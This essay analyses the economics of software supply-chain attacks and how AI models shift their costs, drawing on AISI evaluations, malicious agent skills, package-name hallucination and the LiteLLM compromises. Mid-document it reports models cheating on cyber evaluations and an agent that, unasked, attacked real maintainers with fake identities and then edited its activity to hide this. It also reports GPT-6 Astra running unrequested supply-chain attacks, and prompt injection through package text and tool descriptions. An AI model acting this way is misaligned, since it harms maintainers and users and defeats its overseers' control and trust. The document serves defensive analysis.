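The best public evidence on direct attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. One of its test suites has 95 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty. On expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 solved one task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thought a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, according to Digital Today.

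AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to break into and move through. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and GPT-5.5 completed them all in two of ten attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had done so in six of ten attempts by May 2026, but this figure is second-hand.

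Newer models can also attack real products. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and that it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary account into one with full control. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, set Astra challenges on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did much better than the other tested model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither solved any in the top "Elite" category.

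None of these pass rates can serve as p, the chance that a direct attempt succeeds. A simulated network has no employees to report a slow computer or unplug a server that behaves oddly. If a real company had a 5% chance of shutting the intruder out at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end. AISI also found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

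AISI normally switches off the developers' safety filters for these tests, so criminals who use the public versions get less help. They can avoid the filters by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The filters may therefore delay criminals by only a few months.

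Even a low success rate could make direct attacks cheaper. If an attempt costs $500 in computing and works against one real company in 50, each victim would cost $25,000 on average, half as much as in the worked example. The saving could be larger for mass exploitation of a flaw in a popular product, such as a browser, because finding the flaw is the main expense.

### Exploring a network after a supplier attack

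The SolarWinds attackers had to explore each victim's network by hand. An agent that can complete AISI's simulated attack could do much of this work, so the same skill lowers both the cost of a direct attempt and m, the further cost per usable victim.

This matters most for the largest supplier attacks. If m falls from $1,000 to $100, the cost per victim falls from $5,000 to $4,100 in an attack with 50 victims, but from $1,200 to $300 in an attack with 1,000. AI could also remove the limit on how many victims a criminal group can handle. That limit is one of the better explanations for why criminals haven't switched to supplier attacks. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make it affordable to tailor an attack to each victim.

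There is little evidence that attackers already do this on a large scale. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the August 2025 compromise of Nx, a tool for building software, as an attempt to scale through generative AI.

### Writing packages and winning trust

To compromise a component, an attacker needs the right to publish it and malicious code that people and scanners will miss. AI already seems to help with the code. According to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published in July 2026, many malicious packages used to have broken language, thin documentation or a function copied from earlier malware. Attackers can now surround a backdoor with coherent code, convincing documentation and a plausible development history. They can also make every copy different, so no single pattern matches them all. AWS expects them to add hidden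 instructions telling AI reviewers to approve the package.

AWS gives no figures for how many malicious packages are AI-written or how much longer those packages stay online, and it sells a scanning service. I doubt making packages easier to write has lowered F much, because publishing them already took little effort. AWS found more than 150,000 malicious packages in a single campaign to farm cryptocurrency tokens. Better disguise probably matters more through its effect on w, because it could keep a malicious release online for longer.

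Attackers also need the right to publish, and in the North Korean attacks that AWS describes, they got it by deceiving people. AWS attributes four npm compromises to one group with medium confidence: typo-crypto in March 2025, chalk and debug in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. The group deceived a trusted maintainer in every case except typo-crypto, which AWS considers a small rehearsal. AWS's remarks about AI concern attackers in general, so these cases aren't evidence that AI made the deception easier.

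If the attribution is right, the group that made almost nothing from the chalk and debug attack took over a library with more than 100 million weekly downloads six months later. AWS cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the first attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. A group that can reach that many systems has good reason to try again with a more profitable program. AWS concludes that compromising popular packages is far more efficient than attacking organisations one at a time, but it doesn't give the cost of either.

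AI Shield Daily's *How North Korea Used AI to Infiltrate npm* (2026) links AI more directly to these attackers. The blog relays research by the security company ReversingLabs on a seven-month North Korean campaign with more than 60 malicious npm packages. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus co-authored the code change that introduced malware into a project. This account is second-hand, and a co-author credit doesn't show how much work the model saved.

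### Packages that agents choose

A developer who asks a coding agent for a new feature may never learn which packages the feature uses. An agent with permission to install software can choose the packages, write code that depends on them and run the install command. The developer's direct dependencies, which she would choose herself with ordinary tools, can then be as unfamiliar to her as the transitive ones, which are the packages her direct dependencies rely on.

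AI agents might install the newest version of everything, which would raise uptake (w), but they might also write a small function themselves instead of installing a package for it, which would lower reach (N). Waiting periods and npm's block on unapproved install scripts apply to agents too, although an agent that can edit the project's settings could remove them.

Researchers have mostly measured a narrower problem, how often models recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it, a method known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) summarises the first large study, in which Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented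 21.7%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026, collected 199,840 answers and later checked the names against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was within that range, so the old gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed among leading models, but not among small ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop.

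Attackers don't seem very interested yet in registering the package names that AI models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. A list of the names that every model invented was accidentally public during that time, but people didn't register them noticeably faster than the others, though the comparison was large enough to detect only a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

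The 104 names that all five models invented would be the most valuable to an attacker. They came up 2,699 times in total, so an average one appeared about once in 7,700 answers. If people asked such models 10 million similar questions, that name would appear about 1,300 times. If one appearance in 100 led to an installation and a tenth of those installations were usable, the attacker would get one victim from it. Churilov estimates that finding the names costs only about $1,160, but like attacks with other fake packages, this one doesn't scale.

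The figures could overstate the danger from agents, because Churilov tested models without tools, and an agent can look up a package before installing it. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving the models retrieved information cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. But checking only that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, which an agent could install without getting an error.

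Invented package names lead only to fake packages, so knowing exactly how often agents invent them wouldn't show how quickly agents install a malicious version of a real package. That speed matters much more for attacks like the one on LiteLLM, and no one seems to have measured it well.

### Skills and tool servers

Agents have also created new registries of skills for attackers to use. A skill usually consists of written instructions and sometimes scripts, which run with the user's full permissions. In January 2026, about three months after skills first appeared, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 of them from two registries for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). A search of the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 skills. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously.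 They examined those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 malicious skills amount to about one in 630, compared with one model in 7,700 in the Hugging Face study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough. The skills count is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the 94,093 skills that their first search cleared. One actor was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills, mostly by imitating well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

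ClawHub, another registry, had a far higher share of malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a finding by the technology company Cisco that attackers had planted more than 800 there, about 20% of the total. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they came largely from a few big campaigns. Of these skills, 86% claimed to need other software and told the user or the agent to install it first. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 malicious skills in a scan of ClawHub, but its researchers hadn't had time to check everything their scanner flagged.

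These shares depend heavily on the registry, and a few people can dominate a new one. They also count skills rather than installations. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found high-severity problems in 5.2% of 31,132 skills, but it counted vulnerabilities whether or not anyone had planted them, so the figure doesn't estimate how many skills are malicious. The figure could also be too low, because the study excluded skills whose source had disappeared.

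Tool servers work differently because many run on somebody else's computer. An agent reads a description of each tool to decide when and how to use it. Chu explains that a malicious server can hide instructions in the description and get the agent to send out private data. The server's owner can also change what a tool does without publishing a new version that scanners could examine or a waiting period could delay. AWS describes the same method in ordinary packages that fetch part of their behaviour from a remote address, where one change can make every installed copy malicious at once. The usual limits on w don't apply to such an attack.

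There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many tool servers are malicious. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that the largest group of attack methods involved tools and tool servers. This finding reflects what researchers have studied more than what criminals do. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed defence.

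### Agents that attacked suppliers without instructions

In a few cases, agents have attacked suppliers without being asked. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's incident report. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The attempt took at most four days, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of XZ Utils.

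AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, adds that the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The software developer Simon Willison found the behaviour unsurprising under those conditions. He is probably right that the setup explains a lot, and in some runs a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But a criminal would also provide internet access and remove the filters, so the incident is no less relevant to an attacker's costs.

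The malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 real systems came from a different test. Anthropic reports four incidents in evaluations built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra the chance to attack simulated open-source maintainers. With OpenAI's filters off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra did better than Sol in another simulation of 54,218 tasks, described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, where reviewers flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times. The rate of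 unrequested attacks depends on the situation, so 29.2% shouldn't be read as a prediction for ordinary use.

These incidents are better evidence about F than about scale. The agent in AISI's July test turned to an open-source project to solve a difficult challenge, not to reach many victims. But it did carry out, though badly, the slow, personal work that made the XZ attack expensive. If such an attempt cost $500 and one in 200 succeeded, F would be $100,000, half the value in the worked example. Maintainers would probably notice many of the failures and become more careful, which would raise F again.

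### Where the balance lies now

The evidence is much better for some terms of the comparison than for others.

| Term | Likely effect of AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| c, cost of a direct attempt | Falls | Timed tasks and working attacks on real software |
| p, chance that it succeeds | Rises | Simulated networks, with no results from real companies |
| F, cost of compromising a component | Falls somewhat | AWS's observations, without figures, and a failed attempt on a maintainer |
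| N, reach | Unclear | Mostly conjecture |
| w, share taking the malicious version | May rise | Rates of invented names, but no data on how quickly agents update real packages |
| u, share giving usable access | May rise | Skills have the user's full permissions, but nobody has measured the share |
| m, further cost per usable victim | Falls | Simulated networks, with little evidence from real supplier attacks |

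Measurements so far suggest that AI has helped direct attacks more than supplier attacks. A tenfold fall in c would raise the break-even point in the worked example from about four usable victims to 50. The compromise of Microsoft's agent-framework, which probably gave the attacker fewer than ten usable victims, would then have cost more per victim than direct attacks. The LiteLLM attack, which gave 119 on a cautious estimate, would still have been cheaper.

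Cheap direct attacks would therefore make supplier attacks that reach few victims less attractive, but the most popular components would still be worth attacking. This could change quickly if agents became good at deceiving maintainers or taking over their accounts. If F also fell tenfold, the break-even point would drop back to five victims.

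## Whether shared components help defenders as much as attackers

Defenders have some of the economies of scale that attackers have, because a security check at a shared registry such as PyPI protects everyone who installs software from it. Suppose a registry spends $1 million on a check that protects 10 million installations. The check costs ten cents per installation, and it would cost one cent if there were 100 million. A single check also makes every package in the registry harder to exploit, whereas an attacker usually has to compromise packages one by one.

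Attackers still have an advantage, because a check protects only the routes it covers and an attacker needs just one open route. The check is also a shared component, so a mistake in it can expose every package that relies on it.

### Who may publish

Attackers who alter an existing package first need the right to publish it. Registries have therefore tried to make publishing rights harder to steal, which raises F, the cost of compromising a component. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for all accounts since January 2024, and npm has required it since 2022 for maintainers of its most popular packages.

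Requiring a second factor stops someone who has only a password, but it doesn't stop every kind of phishing. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026) describes an attack in which a fake site passed maintainers' one-time codes on to PyPI before they expired. The attacker then created API tokens and uploaded two malicious releases of num2words, a package that writes numbers out in words. The other weakness is that these tokens let a program publish without a second factor, so a thief who steals one doesn't have to log in.

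Trusted publishing removes the need for permanent tokens. A maintainer tells PyPI once which GitHub repository and automated workflow may publish the package. Whenever that workflow runs, GitHub sends PyPI a signed, short-lived statement identifying it. PyPI checks the signature and returns a publishing token that soon expires. An attacker who controls the workflow can still publish. According to Trail of Bits, more than 30,000 packages used the system by September 2025, still a minority given that developers created 130,000 new projects on PyPI in 2025 alone.

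npm also offers trusted publishing, and until October 2026 its version had a serious flaw. It recognised a trusted repository by its name on GitHub instead of by its permanent ID. Names can change hands, for example when a company renames its account and somebody else registers the old name. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, relays research by the company Bloom Security, which found more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have exploited without stealing any credentials. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report.

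Those packages had just over 10 million downloads between them, or fewer than 7,000 each on average. LiteLLM gets more than twice their combined total in a week. The flaw therefore exposed many packages but gave an attacker little reach through most of them. It also supports both sides of the argument, because one mistake exposed 1,500 packages and GitHub could protect them all with one fix. Bloom says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the packages. It also found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. Registry checks may therefore matter more as people choose fewer of their packages themselves.

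### Records and signatures

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework that grades how reliable a provenance record is. Its first build level requires the maker to provide a record of how the package was built. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, so a developer can't write a false one on a laptop. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

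These requirements raise F by making it harder to pass off a package built elsewhere as the real one. They can also lower w, the share of installations that take a malicious version, but only if users' software checks that the record contains what it should. The standard Python tools didn't yet do this in 2025.

Signing works much the same way for AI models. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that computes a fingerprint of each file in a model's folder and signs the complete list. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year. The list can include templates and settings as well as weights, so a user who checks the signature will notice if somebody has altered any of them since the maker signed them. This would expose the kind of tampering Arif and colleagues demonstrated, as long as the attacker presented the altered copy as the original.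 It wouldn't expose a backdoor that was already in the weights when the maker signed them.

### Closing old releases

In July 2026 PyPI closed a route that attackers hadn't yet used, as far as its staff knew. Somebody who took over a project could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years, and that file could have reached people who had deliberately stayed on the old version. This was possible because releases stayed open to new files indefinitely. A release often consists of several files, such as one for each operating system. A participant in the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* explained that maintainers upload these files separately and have no way to signal that the last one has arrived.

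PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the idea had stalled because some projects used open releases to add support for new versions of Python. Staff then checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The change went ahead after developers at a conference agreed that such projects could publish a new version instead.

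This is probably the best example of concentration helping defenders. A small change to one service lowers w for everyone who stays on old versions, and none of them has to do anything. It also spares PyPI's staff from dealing with releases that mix safe and unsafe files. But the rule doesn't affect new malicious versions, which are what attackers normally publish.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

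LiteLLM is a harder test, because its developers adopted many of these measures after the March 2026 compromise and lost control of their releases again in October. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* says they began using trusted publishing, ran security scans in isolated environments and moved the release process to a separate repository. They also signed their Docker images, which package the program with everything it needs to run. A release normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office. They still planned to add SLSA provenance.

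The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based on LiteLLM's own investigation:

- **27 May:** Somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company soon noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key.
- **10 October:** An attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. With that access, the attacker stole the tokens of two engineers.
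- **The week of 19 October:** LiteLLM wanted to release fixes more often, so it temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release without the office device.
- **21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 UTC:** The attacker overrode the protections on LiteLLM's code and pointed the release process at a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.
- **11:39:** The release process published malicious version 1.107.0 to PyPI. The attacker had used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. Malicious Docker images followed at 11:46.
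- **12:06:** Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack.
- **13:23:** PyPI quarantined the release. The last of the malicious Docker images remained available until 14:20.

During the investigation, LiteLLM suspected that the tokens had come from log files, and some early news reports repeat this. The company later said that parts of its first updates were wrong.

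Trusted publishing and signing both worked as designed. LiteLLM writes that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The registry recognised an authorised workflow, which two authorised engineers' accounts had approved. Abu Ishgair and colleagues describe the general problem that someone who takes over an authorised account can approve a tampered build and look exactly like the account's rightful owner. Revoking one key in May would have prevented this attack. Keeping the office device in the approval process might also have prevented it, although an attacker with an owner's access might have found a way around it.

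LiteLLM has since replaced its signing key, and its *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the pre-October key only for images published before version 1.107.0. Since November the company has signed releases without a stored key, so there is no signing key to steal. Each signature instead identifies the workflow that produced it. But the October attacker used the real workflow, so a signature of the new kind would probably have been valid too.

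Provenance checks could have helped defenders more. The build records for the Docker image listed the lookalike repository as its source, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), so software that accepted only images built from the real repository would have rejected it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* points out that the public source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, so comparing the package with that code could also have revealed the difference. This information was available from the start, but people's installation tools weren't set up to use it.

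The registry was also slow to act after others had detected the attack. Several security companies spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but the package stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). On the same cautious assumptions as for the March attack, that would mean 49 usable victims at a cost of about $5,100 each, compared with $50,000 for a direct victim.

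If downloads arrived at a steady rate, there had been only about 2,800 by the sixth minute. A quarantine at that point would have left the attacker with about three usable victims at more than $70,000 each, which is more expensive than attacking them directly. A registry that removes malware as soon as scanners find it can therefore make compromising even a very popular package more expensive per victim than direct attacks. It is difficult to do this without mistakenly removing many legitimate releases.

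These estimates of victims may be much too low. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. That is about 20 times the 119 victims estimated for March, though a domain that appears in stolen data isn't necessarily a usable victim.

### What users can do themselves

Users can limit the damage without waiting for a registry or a maintainer, for example by pinning dependencies to exact versions, as a lock file does, which lowers w. In March, pinning protected everyone who used LiteLLM's official Docker image. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image installed pinned dependencies, so it never fetched the malicious versions from PyPI.

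In October the image itself was malicious. It reached people who had asked for the image labelled "latest", but not those who had named an older version. Pinning therefore has to cover the outermost component as well as the ones inside it. Like a waiting period, pinning also delays security fixes.

More people may have pinned their versions or delayed updates after March. The malicious versions were downloaded about 780 times a minute in the first attack and about 470 times a minute in the second. LiteLLM's usual 23 million downloads a week would come to roughly 237,000 in 104 minutes, so downloads of the bad version were about a fifth of normal traffic, well below the 40–50% that PyPI had estimated in March. The two sets of figures come from different sources and different times of day, so they only weakly suggest that users had become more careful.

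Other measures, such as isolated builds, lower u, the share of compromised installations that give usable access. An isolated build runs other people's code on a machine that holds no valuable secrets. The March attack began with a compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's automated build system. If a scanner can't reach publishing credentials, an attacker who compromises it can't use it to take over the next package. Isolation therefore also lowers R, the number of further packages that each compromised package leads to.

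Short-lived credentials help if they expire before the thief tries them. In October the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials after about four and a half hours, apparently to find accounts that could run AI models at the victims' expense. A one-hour credential would have expired by then. Short lifetimes wouldn't stop malware that uses a credential as soon as it finds one.

A company can also restrict outbound connections so that a program can contact only the addresses it needs. The October malware sent stolen data to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. A LiteLLM server needs to reach AI providers and little else, so a short list of permitted addresses would have blocked the theft. Such a list is harder to write for a developer's laptop. Some malware also uses services that most companies allow, as the Shai-Hulud worm did when it posted stolen data on GitHub.

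If these measures had cut u from 10% to 1% in the October attack, the attacker would have had about five usable victims at roughly $41,000 each, close to the cost of a direct attack. The measures also avoid the free-riding problem that discourages people from reviewing code, because a company that isolates its builds gets most of the benefit itself, whether or not others do the same.

### Where attackers go next

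One objection is that attackers move to another trusted channel. *Intel 471 Warns of Expanding Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) summarises a report by Intel 471, a company that sells information about criminals, on attacks between September 2025 and June 2026. The company found that attackers had spread from packages to build systems, editor extensions and AI coding tools, and it expects trusted publishing and stronger provenance to push them further towards these targets.

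The two LiteLLM attacks fit this pattern. In March the attackers uploaded malicious packages to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. In October an attacker took over the release process instead. But moving to another channel takes effort. The second attacker needed a leaked key, an owner's token, two engineers' tokens and a temporarily relaxed rule. Intel 471's evidence shows that attackers adapt, but it doesn't show that the new routes are as easy as the old ones or that the total number of victims stays the same.

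The effect also depends on a component's popularity. Suppose new safeguards double F from $200,000 to $400,000. In the worked example, the break-even point rises from about four usable victims to about eight. That protects a package that would yield six victims, but not one that would yield 49. Measures that only raise F therefore push attackers towards the most popular components. Protecting those also requires lowering w and u, through faster removal and better precautions by users.

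### Who pays for shared defences

Shared defences cost very little per user, but somebody has to pay for them. PyPI handled 2.56 trillion requests in 2025 and has a safety team of one person, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. If that person cost $200,000 a year, an invented figure, that would be about eight cents per million requests. Alpha-Omega, a grant programme backed by large technology companies, funds the work of the two engineers behind the rule on old releases. A few companies with a lot to lose are paying for a service that protects everyone, as Varian's model predicts.

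Funding maintainers could raise F where it is lowest, because unpaid volunteers have little time to revoke old keys or examine a new contributor's work. But funding isn't a complete answer, since LiteLLM is backed by a company with its own director of security and still left a leaked key active for almost five months.

The European Union instead places legal duties on those who sell products. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. These reports could lower u if customers learn sooner that they need to replace their credentials. From December 2027, manufacturers must also take due care when they use other people's components, including open-source ones, and tell maintainers about any flaws they find in them.

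The Act largely spares open-source developers. Volunteers who publish code without making money from it have no duties under it. Foundations and other organisations that support a project for commercial use can count as "open-source software stewards", which must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators but can't be fined. A company that sells its own open-source software has the same duties as any other manufacturer.

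These rules put the burden on businesses that earn money from the software, but don't require them to pay the maintainers they rely on. The rules may still make shared reviews more attractive. In the earlier example, a full review of updates paid for itself only if at least 50 companies shared it. The Act allows fines of €15 million, or more for the largest companies. If every $5 million loss in that example also led to a €15 million fine, which is an extreme assumption, about a dozen companies would be enough, but the full review would still be far too expensive for a single company.
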